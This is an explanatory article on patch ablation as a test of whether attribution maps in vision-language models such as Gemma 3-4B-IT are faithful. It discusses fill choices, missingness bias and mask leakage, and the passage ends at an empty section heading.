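# Patch ablation as a test of attribution maps in vision-language models, and what it can say about sparse autoencoders and transcoders

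## What an attribution map claims and how removing patches checks it

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and generates text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about the image. An attribution map explains one word of that output by scoring each region of the image for how much it contributed to the word. Patch ablation tests the map by removing the regions with the highest scores, running the model again and measuring how far the probability of the word falls.

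The test matters at the moment because it has been used to compare two research tools, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Both are learned dictionaries that break the activity inside a model into many separate features. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) made attribution maps for Google's model Gemma 3-4B-IT with each tool, and reported that removing the regions picked with transcoders changed the model's output more. How strongly that result favours transcoders depends on what patch ablation measures, which in turn depends on how a picture becomes a word inside the model.

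### From image to word

Damianos and colleagues studied the internals of Gemma 3-4B-IT, a model with about four billion parameters that Google tuned to follow instructions (hence "IT"). *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines the same model. Gemma 4 has since succeeded the Gemma 3 family (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

The first component is an image encoder, a vision transformer called SigLIP. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it accepts only square images of 896 × 896 pixels, so images of other shapes are squeezed or stretched to fit. An optional procedure cuts awkwardly shaped images into several square crops and encodes each one. The encoder divides the square into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each patch. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient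 Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection brings each of the resulting 256 vectors to the width of the language model, 2,560 numbers. These 256 vectors are the image tokens.

Each image token therefore covers a block of 4 × 4 encoder patches, a square of 56 × 56 pixels, or about 0.4% of the picture. In work on this model, "patch" can mean either a single encoder patch or this larger square. A map computed from the language model's own activations uses the larger squares, so it has 256 scores rather than 4,096. The encoder's layers pass information between patches before the averaging, so a token can also contain information from outside its square.

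The second component is a language model of 34 layers. The projection makes image tokens the same length as the vectors that represent pieces of text, so the model can place both in one sequence; *PaliGemma* (2024) gives the same reason for the projection in an earlier Google model. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between positions, then a feed-forward sublayer, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer adds its result to the existing vector at that position. In Gemma 3, an image token can use information from the image tokens before and after it, but a text token can use only what comes before it.

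For attribution, this means that information about the image reaches the position where the model predicts the next word only through attention, although the MLPs process it at each step. Five of every six layers limit attention to a span of 1,024 tokens, but 256 image tokens and a short caption fit within that span, so in a captioning experiment attention can reach the whole image in all 34 layers.

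After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each of the roughly 262,000 entries in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w)}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

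### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution map is made for one step of that process, the prediction of a single token called the target token. The same picture needs a different map for each target. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows this with an image classifier that gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

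*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two ways an explanation, such as an attribution map, can be good, which researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction.

If a model outputs "boat" for a harbour scene because the lower half of the picture is water, a faithful map gives high scores to the water and almost nothing to the hull, even though most people who look at it will call it wrong. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that an older type of image classifier relied mainly on water at the bottom of the image to predict "boat", for almost all samples in the dataset. The same classifier recognised some horses only by a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable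 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the benchmark's organisers had overlooked the watermark for years.

Models that generate text have the same weakness. In *SpurLens* (2025), recognition of objects dropped significantly when their usual surroundings were missing, and the presence of such surroundings raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of hallucinated objects 26-fold. A faithful map of a hallucinated object would have to highlight something else, since the object is not in the picture.

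The opposite failure, a map that looks sensible but explains nothing about the classification, is harder to notice. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a heatmap that neatly covers a handwritten 3 but does not show which strokes separate it from an 8 or a 9.

Agreement with human annotations does not measure whether a map is faithful to the model. One common score counts how often a map's highest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, this score penalises a map that correctly marks the road. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also ask researchers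 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample.

Damianos and colleagues report larger effects under ablation for transcoder maps, which bears on faithfulness. They also report that these maps better match semantically relevant regions, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

### The procedure

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. Such claims can be stress-tested, and the test for a vision-language model works as follows.

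1. Run the model on the image and the prompt, choose a target token in the output, and record its probability.
2. Compute the attribution map for that token and rank the patches by score.
3. Remove the top $M$ patches, or the image tokens that belong to them.
4. Run the model again with the same prompt and the same preceding words, and read off the probability of the same target token.
5. Compare the two runs, for instance by the drop $\Delta p = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{ablated}}$.

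Step 4 keeps the preceding words fixed so that the target's probabilities can be compared like for like. If the model wrote a new caption, the target might appear in a different position or not at all.

Suppose the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.62, and removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowers it to 0.18, a drop of 0.44. If removing ten random patches lowers it only to 0.60, the map has identified patches that the prediction depends on. If removing ten random patches lowers it to 0.20, the map is hardly better than chance, and the large drop mostly reflects how poorly the model handles missing patches.

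Removing patches tests the counterfactual claim that the model would have given the target token a lower probability without them. A ranking implies something stronger, that removing the top patches would lower the probability more than removing the same number from further down. This holds without qualification only if patches contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind the use of heatmaps in general but do not endorse. For example, if an image shows two boats in a harbour, removing either one may leave the probability of "boat" unchanged because the other is enough, yet a map that gives both high scores is not mistaken. The words already written may also make the target likely without any help from the image. In both cases, a small drop in probability is weak evidence against the map.

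### Why a reading from one run is not enough

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) groups the methods for making maps by whether they use attention weights, use gradients, propagate relevance backwards through the layers, or perturb the input. Perturbation methods are slow because they run the model many times on altered images. The others compute their scores from a single run on the intact image, so an argument or a test is needed to relate those scores to how the model's output would change if the image were different.

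An attention sublayer computes, for each position $t$, a weighted sum $\sum_i a_{t,i} v_i$, where $a_{t,i}$ is the weight on position $i$ and $v_i$ is the value vector at position $i$. A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum. The experiments in *See What You Are Told* (2025) found image tokens roughly like this, with high attention weights and no contribution to the output. *CAPA* (2026) qualifies this finding. Among the tokens that attract unusual amounts of attention in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, some contribute little and can be removed, but others contribute a great deal, and the attention weight alone does not distinguish the two groups.

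Attention on the image can also depend on the length of the model's attention window. Some layers of Gemma 4 have a limited window, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that an image of about 1,080 tokens received 51% to 60% of the question's attention in those layers. When the image was cut to 261 tokens, attention spread to the text before it, and the absolute weight on the strongest image token fell three- to five-fold. The original weights therefore partly reflected the length of the window, so they were not a reliable measure of visual importance.

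A gradient is a better-founded quantity, but it measures the effect of a very small change, because it is the slope of the target's logit at the actual input. Removing a patch is a large change, and a function can be flat at one point and fall steeply a little further on. Samek and colleagues add that a derivative describes which changes would make an image more or less like a car, not what in the image is evidence for a car. In their tests, maps made from derivatives did worse than a random ordering of regions on one set of photographs. On another set, with the same classifier, they did clearly better than random, at least for the first regions removed.

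*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of map on recent models by how well each predicts the effects of ablation. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average score was 0.31 for random maps, 0.40 for raw attention and 0.64 for the gradient with respect to the input pixels. Removing the five top-ranked regions gave average drops of 0.10, 0.29 and 0.76 respectively. A single run therefore contains usable information, much more in gradients than in raw attention, but it took interventions to establish that.

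Maps from sparse autoencoders and transcoders need the ablation test as much as any other. Damianos and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by a gradient term, so their maps are also computed from a single run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls a more basic worry from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's weights are randomised, and so cannot be explaining the model. Ablation partly guards against this because the map only determines which patches are removed, and the result comes from the model's own output.

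### Where the test came from

The earliest version, pixel flipping, was a test for image classifiers. Its inventors applied it to handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, where nearly every pixel is black or white and removing one can simply mean inverting it, as *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) recounts. Colour photographs have no such obvious opposite. Samek and colleagues therefore generalised the idea to regions: they replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and averaged the drop in the classifier's score $f$ over the steps and over all images,

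$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements and the angle brackets mean the average over images. They removed 100 regions, 15.7% of each picture, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and compared every method with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation came out best on all three. (One of the authors, Bach, had earlier proposed that method with others.)

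Petsiuk and colleagues expressed the test as a pair of curves, the form many researchers know. The deletion curve tracks the probability of a class as the pixels the map marks as important are removed, and a small area under it is evidence for the map. The insertion curve tracks the same probability as those pixels are restored to a blurred image, so a large area is better.

A curve also shows changes that a single cut-off hides. In a comparison in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a method called Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest decline at first, but the decline then stalled, so the method's advantage depends on where the experimenter stops. Damianos and colleagues stop at 1, 5 or 10 patches. The way they map tokens back to pixels suggests that each patch corresponds to one image token, in which case ten patches cover 3.9% of the image.

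### Three choices in every version

Researchers must choose how to remove a patch. Damianos and colleagues set patches to zero, Samek and colleagues filled regions with noise, and Kang and colleagues left the image tokens in place but blocked all attention to them. Each method gives the model a different input, and the replacement can itself change the output.

The test also depends on which patches are used for comparison. In the harbour example, the drop of 0.44 was meaningful only when compared with the effect of removing ten random patches. Random patches are the easiest baseline to beat, and patches on the object or patches picked by another attribution map would make the test stricter.

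The measured effect of removing a patch depends on the scale. Drops in probability from 0.90 to 0.89 and from 0.02 to 0.01 are the same size in $\Delta p$, but on the logarithmic scale that Kang and colleagues use, the first is about 0.01 and the second about 0.69.

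## How a patch is removed and what is put in its place

An image encoder takes a full grid of pixels, and Gemma's language model takes 256 image tokens per picture. Neither has an input that represents a missing patch. To remove a patch, a researcher must therefore choose where to intervene and, in most cases, what to put in its place.

### Where to intervene

The oldest method edits the picture before the encoder processes it. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, removing the region behind one image token means painting over a square of 56 × 56 pixels. The encoder then mixes the altered patches with the others, so the vectors for the rest of the picture change as well. The language model still receives 256 image tokens, including one for the painted square. None contains anything from the region's original pixels, so any remaining information about the region comes from its surroundings or from the text. But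 the fall in the target's probability combines the effects of the lost content, the paint, and the changes in all the other tokens, and the experiment cannot separate them.

An experimenter can instead let the encoder process the intact picture, then change the image token for a region before it enters the language model. This edit acts on the same units that the language model's attribution map scores, and it leaves the other 255 tokens as they were. Those tokens can still carry traces of the removed region, however, because the encoder mixes information between patches. If the probability barely changes, the region may be irrelevant, or the model may have used the same information from another token.

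A token set to zero still affects the computation. In an attention sublayer, the weight on position $i$ is proportional to $\exp(s_i)$, where the score $s_i$ comes from the dot product of the query vector at the receiving position and the key vector at position $i$. In a layer without bias terms, a zeroed token has a zero key and a zero value vector, so its score is 0. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, it still receives attention, about seven times as much as a token with a score of −2. Its value vector adds nothing to the sum, so the attention it receives only reduces the contributions of the other tokens. The first attention sublayer also writes information from other image tokens into the zeroed position, so it does not stay empty.

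Attention masking avoids this dilution by setting $s_i$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so they grow. If the masked tokens held a share $A$ of the attention, every other weight is multiplied by $1/(1-A)$. For example, masking tokens that held 20% of the attention raises every other weight by 25%. This rescaling is a side effect, but masking adds no made-up content.

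The result also depends on which connections the experimenter cuts. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked attention to the whole image in a vision-language model. When only the generated words could not attend to the image, information still reached them through the prompt's tokens, and the responses reached an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect. When the prompt's tokens could not attend to the image, the model failed completely, although the generated words still had direct access. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention from the question's tokens to a region of interest in the image in LLaVA-1.5-13b. That tests whether the question's tokens draw on the region. Patch ablation tests whether the output depends on the region by any route, so the mask has to cover every receiving position, including the other image tokens.

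Even a complete mask in the language model doesn't remove the information that the encoder has already mixed from the masked patches into the others. To exclude that information too, the experimenter has to remove the patches before the encoder's first attention layer.

### What to put in the gap

Removed patches are often filled with zeros, but what zero means depends on the stage at which the patch is replaced. In raw pixel values, zero is black. Many pipelines first subtract an average from each pixel, which makes zero the average shade. At the input of the language model, zero is just a vector whose entries are all zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace the preference for black to the intuition that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. They point out that the choice becomes arbitrary once the model has bias terms or the experimenter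 masks only part of the picture.

Researchers still routinely replace patches with zeros. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, test maps for vision transformers by setting 196 patches to zero one at a time. On ImageNet, their own method has a faithfulness score of 0.3824, and the runner-up has 0.3691. They report that the lead is statistically significant, but a significance test cannot show whether the 0.013 gap would remain if they replaced the patches with something other than zeros.

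Filling a patch with the dataset's mean colour avoids extremes of brightness but still leaves a flat square with hard edges. Random noise or shuffled pixels replace the flat square with a texture that photographs rarely contain.

Blurring a patch removes its fine detail but keeps its colour and rough shape. Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs and could still roughly make out the label by eye. Blurring therefore tests whether the output depends on the patch's detail, so a small effect does not mean the patch was unimportant.

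Work on vision-language models has no settled convention for what replaces a removed patch. Shen uses a blurred image as the reference, while *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses a blank canvas in its tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both report deletion and insertion at 5%, 15% and 30% of the picture, and both rescale the results so that the fully replaced picture sets the bottom of the scale. Because that picture is blurred in one paper and blank in the other, the same score means different things in each.

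Inside the language model, the counterpart of the mean colour is an average image token, computed over many pictures. It keeps what image tokens have in common and removes what distinguishes a particular one. When building attribution maps, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each token's own contribution. However, vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical vector, and the encoder may never produce anything like it. To measure how much the image as a whole matters, Yuan and colleagues instead substitute the embedding of the pad token, a filler that evens out the lengths of text sequences.

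The most elaborate way to fill the gap is inpainting, in which a generative model produces plausible content. This gives the most natural images, but it can restore the evidence that the experimenter wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a well-known example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map marks the snow. If the experimenter removes the snow and the generative model adds new snow to match the rest of the image, the classifier's output doesn't change, and the test wrongly counts against the map.

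Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one scattered and one structured, for which a generative model reconstructs nearly the same picture. Both masks would receive the same deletion score. With inpainting, the result depends partly on what the generative model can fill in from the surroundings.

### When the model reacts to the hole

A drop in probability supports a map only if the lost evidence caused it. It can also come about as follows.

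1. The model learned from ordinary photographs. Few of them contain flat black squares, and some of those that do show particular things, such as crossword puzzles.
2. The ablated picture contains many black squares, so the model computes features that belong to crosswords.
3. Probabilities sum to one, so when "crossword" rises, other answers fall, including the target.
4. The experimenter records a drop and credits the map with finding the evidence.

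An input unlike anything in the training data is out of distribution. In 2022, Jain and colleagues documented how such inputs affect image classifiers and called the resulting error missingness bias. They removed 16 × 16 pixel squares from ImageNet photographs and compared two types of classifier, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a picture without holes. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, the same type of network as Gemma's image encoder.

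When patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 labeled it "crossword puzzle" if the patches were random, "jigsaw puzzle" if they were the most salient, and "cliff dwelling" if they were the least salient. All three labels were wrong, so the choice of patches hardly mattered. Across many images, the model's predictions were largely unrelated to the content once a quarter of the image was black.

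This bias can make patch ablation useless as a test. Jain and colleagues compared four kinds of map on ResNet-50: maps made for that network, maps made for a copy trained from a different random initialization, maps made for the vision transformer, and random maps. Removing the patches ranked highest by each map changed the network's prediction about equally often for all four kinds.

A rough way to write the problem down is to split the drop for a map $A$ into a part $E_A$ from lost evidence and a part $S_A$ from the strangeness of the picture. The difference between two maps is then

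$$\Delta p_A - \Delta p_B \approx (E_A - E_B) + (S_A - S_B)$$

The terms in the last bracket cancel only if both masks make the input equally unusual for the model. Removing the same number of patches does not guarantee this, since one map may mark a compact block and the other may mark scattered patches. Removing random patches as a control estimates $S$ only for scattered masks, because random patches are nearly always scattered.

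Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can leave out a patch without putting anything in its place. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, marks each with its position, and can process any number of the resulting tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches and let the others keep their original positions. With this method, ViT-S mostly kept its answer when unimportant patches were removed, and when the answer did change, it stayed related to the picture (one version of the flatworm became a sea slug). In the comparison of four maps, removing patches according to the maps made for ViT-S itself now changed its answer fastest, followed by the maps from its twin with a different random start. Removing them according to random maps changed the answer very little.

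*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes dropped tokens as free of missingness bias, but Jain and colleagues claim only a substantial reduction, which fits their data better. They also found that a vision transformer with blacked-out pixels was already much less biased than ResNet-50, though dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Black squares are therefore a smaller problem for an encoder like Gemma's than the flatworm example suggests.

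It is less clear how well dropping works in a vision-language model, because the evidence comes from classifiers, which have one transformer rather than two. Dropping image tokens between the encoder and the language model doesn't remove information that the encoder has already mixed into other tokens. Dropping patches before the encoder solves this, but Gemma's averaging step requires a full grid, so the experimenter has to drop whole blocks of 4 × 4 patches and their image tokens. The language model would then receive fewer image tokens than usual, which may be unlike the inputs it was trained on.

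Other remedies keep the same filling and reduce its effects. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) fits a correction to a model's outputs for ablated inputs. The correction works better when it is specific to the share of the input that is missing, because the bias changes with that share. A curve that runs from a few patches to the whole picture therefore has different amounts of bias at its two ends. For a similar reason, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits its tests on multimodal models to 10%, 20% and 30% of the picture, to compare maps before large masks and unnatural fillings dominate the result.

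### What the shape of the mask gives away

A mask can also carry information about the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, for a version of the test that trains a new classifier on the ablated pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In their example, the task is to tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the experimenter removes it. The new classifier can still answer correctly from which half has the hole, so accuracy does not fall and the good map gets a bad score.

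In the language of information theory, the class information left in the ablated picture $x'$ splits into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The test should measure the first term, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero when the mask can be determined from the image, as when the removed patches are filled with a fixed colour.

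Rong and colleagues found that the leak was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A classifier trained only on the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full pictures.

To hide the mask, they fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, 1/6 for each of the four direct ones and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. To test this, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. When they trained a new classifier, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Without training a new classifier, it rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

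Tests on vision-language models do not retrain the model, so it cannot learn what a particular mask means. Yet the figures improved nearly as much without retraining. This may be partly because the smoother filling also looks more natural, in which case the gain has little to do with leakage. A weaker form of leakage remains possible even in a fixed model. If a map traces a boat closely, removing the patches it marks leaves a boat-shaped hole, and a model that has learned outlines could still respond to it, though the outline would be coarse with 56-pixel squares.

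*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes a dilemma in which established tests on real images either show the model pictures that do not match its training or leak information about the class. Its protocol aligns training and test conditions exactly and uses masks that are independent of both the class and the image, which makes $I(C;M)$ zero. Aligning the training is rarely practical for a large vision-language model that someone else has trained.

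### How a change of filling reorders the maps

Comparisons between maps may depend on the filling, because different fillings can distort the test in different ways. Suppose the logit for "boat", z, is a sum of contributions, and two patches of a harbour photograph matter, one showing bright, smooth water and the other the thin lines of a mast and its rigging. Each patch contributes through its overall brightness and its fine detail. Together the two patches add 4 and everything else adds −2.5, so the logit is 1.5. If the logits for the rest of the vocabulary stay constant such that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability of "boat" is 0.82.

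| Patch removed | From brightness | From detail | $p$ after zeros | $p$ after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Mast | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Filling a patch with zeros removes the contributions of both its brightness and its detail, while blurring it removes only the contribution of its detail. This can change which attribution map scores better. In this example, one map ranks the water patch first and another ranks the mast patch first, and each map is tested by removing its top patch. With zeros, the water map scores better, with a drop of 0.49 against 0.39. With blur, the mast map scores better, with a drop of 0.32 against 0.03. The model is the same in both tests, and the example leaves out any effect of altered pictures being unfamiliar to it. The water map is therefore right about which patch matters more when brightness and detail are both removed,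 and the mast map is right when only detail is removed.

Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. If the experimenter replaces pixels with zeros, the best possible map ranks them by $x_i w_i$. If the experimenter adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, only $w_i$ matters. (Their proof says that the largest weights should come first in that case, which appears to have the sign reversed. Such noise brightens a pixel by one half on average, so adding it to pixels with large positive weights raises the output. The two fillings call for different maps either way.)

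They then compared attribution methods on two real networks, using eleven fillings and 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50, and nine fillings and 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer. On both networks, the ranking by deletion changed so much with the filling that they consider deletion unreliable for comparing methods. Insertion gave stable rankings on the ResNet-50 and slightly unstable ones on the vision transformer.

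The stability of insertion is only limited reassurance, because the test starts from a picture made entirely of filling. On ResNet-50, about 80% of the score came from steps at which the picture was still far out of distribution, so a map can score well by quickly bringing the picture closer to the distribution. Deletion starts from the intact picture, and most of its score comes from steps at which the picture is still fairly normal. This also makes deletion more sensitive to the effects of the filling.

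Picard and colleagues also looked for a filling without these faults. They measured how much information each filling removes by the fall in the model's logits, and how strange it makes the picture by the distance to the nearest known example in the model's internal representation. The common fillings that removed more information also produced stranger pictures. As an alternative, they computed an image for each model that brings the activations before its last layer close to zero. This image balanced the two measures better, but it looks different for every network, and the optimisation that produces it may not find the best solution.

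### Telling real maps from random ones

Another way to judge a filling is to check whether real attribution maps score differently from random ones when it is used. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, did this for three common edits (deleting pixels, blurring them and replacing them with a mean) and for their own inpainting method. They removed between 10% and 50% of the picture and measured the gap between the scores of established attribution methods and those of random maps, adjusted for the spread of the scores.

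On VGG, a convolutional network, the average distance was 0.18 for deletion, 0.10 for the mean, 0.42 for blur and 0.55 for inpainting. Results with deletion and the mean barely depended on whether a map was real. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the type of encoder that vision-language models use, blur (0.59) and the mean (0.54) did about as well as inpainting (0.57), and only deletion failed (0.19). The paper's general warning is therefore based mostly on results from convolutional networks.

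The inpainting method also changes what the test measures. It uses a generative model to paint the classifier's second choice into the marked region, then checks whether the classifier switches to that class. A switch may show that the region is a good place to put a new object, rather than that it held the evidence for the old one. The score also includes a weight computed from the attribution method's own map of the altered picture, so it depends partly on the method being tested. Cohen and colleagues add a user study in which 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the new metric ranked first. This preference is evidence that the maps are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the classifier's computation.

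The most direct comparison of fillings with attention masking comes from medicine. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% on 116 test samples and measured the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). They either filled the removed patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking. The black and white values were far outside the normal range, and the lowest intensity was a milder option.

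| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When patches are replaced with black, every map scores about the same as the random one. No map beats random by more than 0.009, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With three classes, a model whose output no longer depended on the scan would average about 0.33, and black patches push the model close to that level whichever patches they cover. Under attention masking, HiResCAM is clearly better than random, and the two best maps beat random by 0.176.

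Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed, and they recommend attention masking as the most principled method. Their data support the recommendation better than the conclusion about rankings. Gradient Attention Rollout leads when patches are filled with black, Grad-CAM leads when they are filled with white or the lowest intensity, and the two tie under masking, but their confidence intervals overlap widely for every removal method. The choice of filling does clearly change whether the test can distinguish anything at all. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only one task and one architecture, and that the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

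### What a drop in probability can support

If the experimenter edits pixels, a drop in the word's probability supports a claim about the picture, namely that the model is less likely to produce the word when this region looks different in this particular way. The drop does not locate the evidence within the model, since the edit changes all the tokens. If the experimenter instead edits tokens or masks attention to them, a drop supports a claim about those tokens, which is the kind of claim needed to test a map computed inside the language model. The absence of a drop then proves little about the picture, because other tokens may hold the same content.

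When patches are replaced with zeros, black or another strong fill, a large drop in the model's score is weak evidence for the map unless removing similarly arranged patches, chosen without the map, causes a much smaller drop. Blurring a region can show that its fine detail matters, but it cannot show that the region is irrelevant, because the model may need only the colour or rough shape that remains. Inpainting can show that the output depends on content that the surroundings do not imply. It cannot test a map that marks the background, because generative models restore background best.

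Comparing two maps requires more than testing one, since their masks may differ in shape and a replacement may destroy different things in each map's patches. If removing one map's patches disturbs the model more under both blur and attention masking, the difference is hard to attribute to the replacement, because blur keeps part of the content and adds nothing foreign, while masking removes the whole token and puts nothing in its place. A difference measured only with zeros, the one replacement in the examples that Damianos and colleagues present for Gemma, shows that zeroing one map's patches disturbs the model more, but doesn't establish whether those patches held more of the evidence.

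## What an image token holds: object, high-norm and random patches compared

In patch ablation, an experimenter might replace the image token at the position of a boat's mast and treat the result as the effect of losing the mast. This is correct only if the token holds what was visible at that position. The design of an image encoder does not guarantee this, but several research groups have tested it by removing different sets of tokens and comparing how much performance drops.

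### Why a token may not match its square

The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector at the mast's position could describe the whole harbour, and vectors elsewhere could describe the mast. Gemma also averages the vectors of 16 patches to make each image token, which further weakens the link between a token and what appears at its position. If the mast crosses four of those patches, they supply a quarter of the average, and patches of sky supply the rest.

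There is also evidence that some background tokens lose most of their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied image encoders without a language model. In Meta's encoder DINOv2, most tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens came mainly from plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

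Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers recovered an ordinary token's exact grid position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8%. High-norm tokens also held less information about the pixels of their own patch. However, from a single high-norm token, a classifier could identify the type of an aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues hypothesise that large encoders learn to recognise redundant patches and use those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image. When they gave the encoder a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. Later papers often call the high-norm patch tokens themselves "register tokens".

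If a vision-language model relied on such tokens, it might output "boat" based on a token in the sky. Removing the tokens at the hull would then have little effect, and an attribution map that highlighted the sky would be faithful.

Researchers still disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to fewer than ten neurons in the encoder's MLPs, which explains how they arise but not what they hold. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) argues that they hold information about the particular image, but it also notes that high-norm tokens from different images are extremely similar, which seems hard to reconcile with that claim. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) concludes that they carry background texture and structure, based on captions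 that Gemma 3 wrote for the patches where the relevant features were most active. High-norm tokens occur mainly in the background, so the captions would probably mention background regardless of what the tokens contained.

### Keeping only pictures where the object matters

An experiment on where the model gets the word "boat" needs pictures in which the word depends on the boat's pixels. In many pictures it doesn't, because the model can infer the object from its surroundings. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, measured how often this happens by erasing an object from each photograph with inpainting and testing three vision-language models. The models wrongly answered yes to questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" in 56% to 70% of cases. When asked to list the objects in the picture, the models still named the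 missing one in 27% to 45% of cases.

If a model can infer the boat from the rest of the picture, removing the boat's tokens would change little, even if those tokens held all the encoder's information about the boat. To exclude such pictures, the experimenter runs the model on the original and on a copy with the object removed, and keeps the picture only if the model identifies the object in the original but not in the copy.

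The filter removes the object from the picture's pixels, whereas the ablation acts on tokens. If a picture passes the filter, its evidence for "boat" is in the boat's region, and the only open question is which tokens carry that evidence into the language model. Inpainting suits the filter better than noise because noise can disrupt a model that would otherwise have identified the missing object from the rest of the picture, and the picture would then pass for the wrong reason.

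The filter also narrows what the results cover. Of the 6,403 objects Schaumlöffel and colleagues started with, 2,248 (about 35%) passed for all three models. The filter discards harbour scenes in which a model outputs "boat" because of the water. In the remaining pictures, the object's own region must affect the model's output, so comparing an outline of the object with an attribution map favours the outline from the start.

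### Removing the object's tokens

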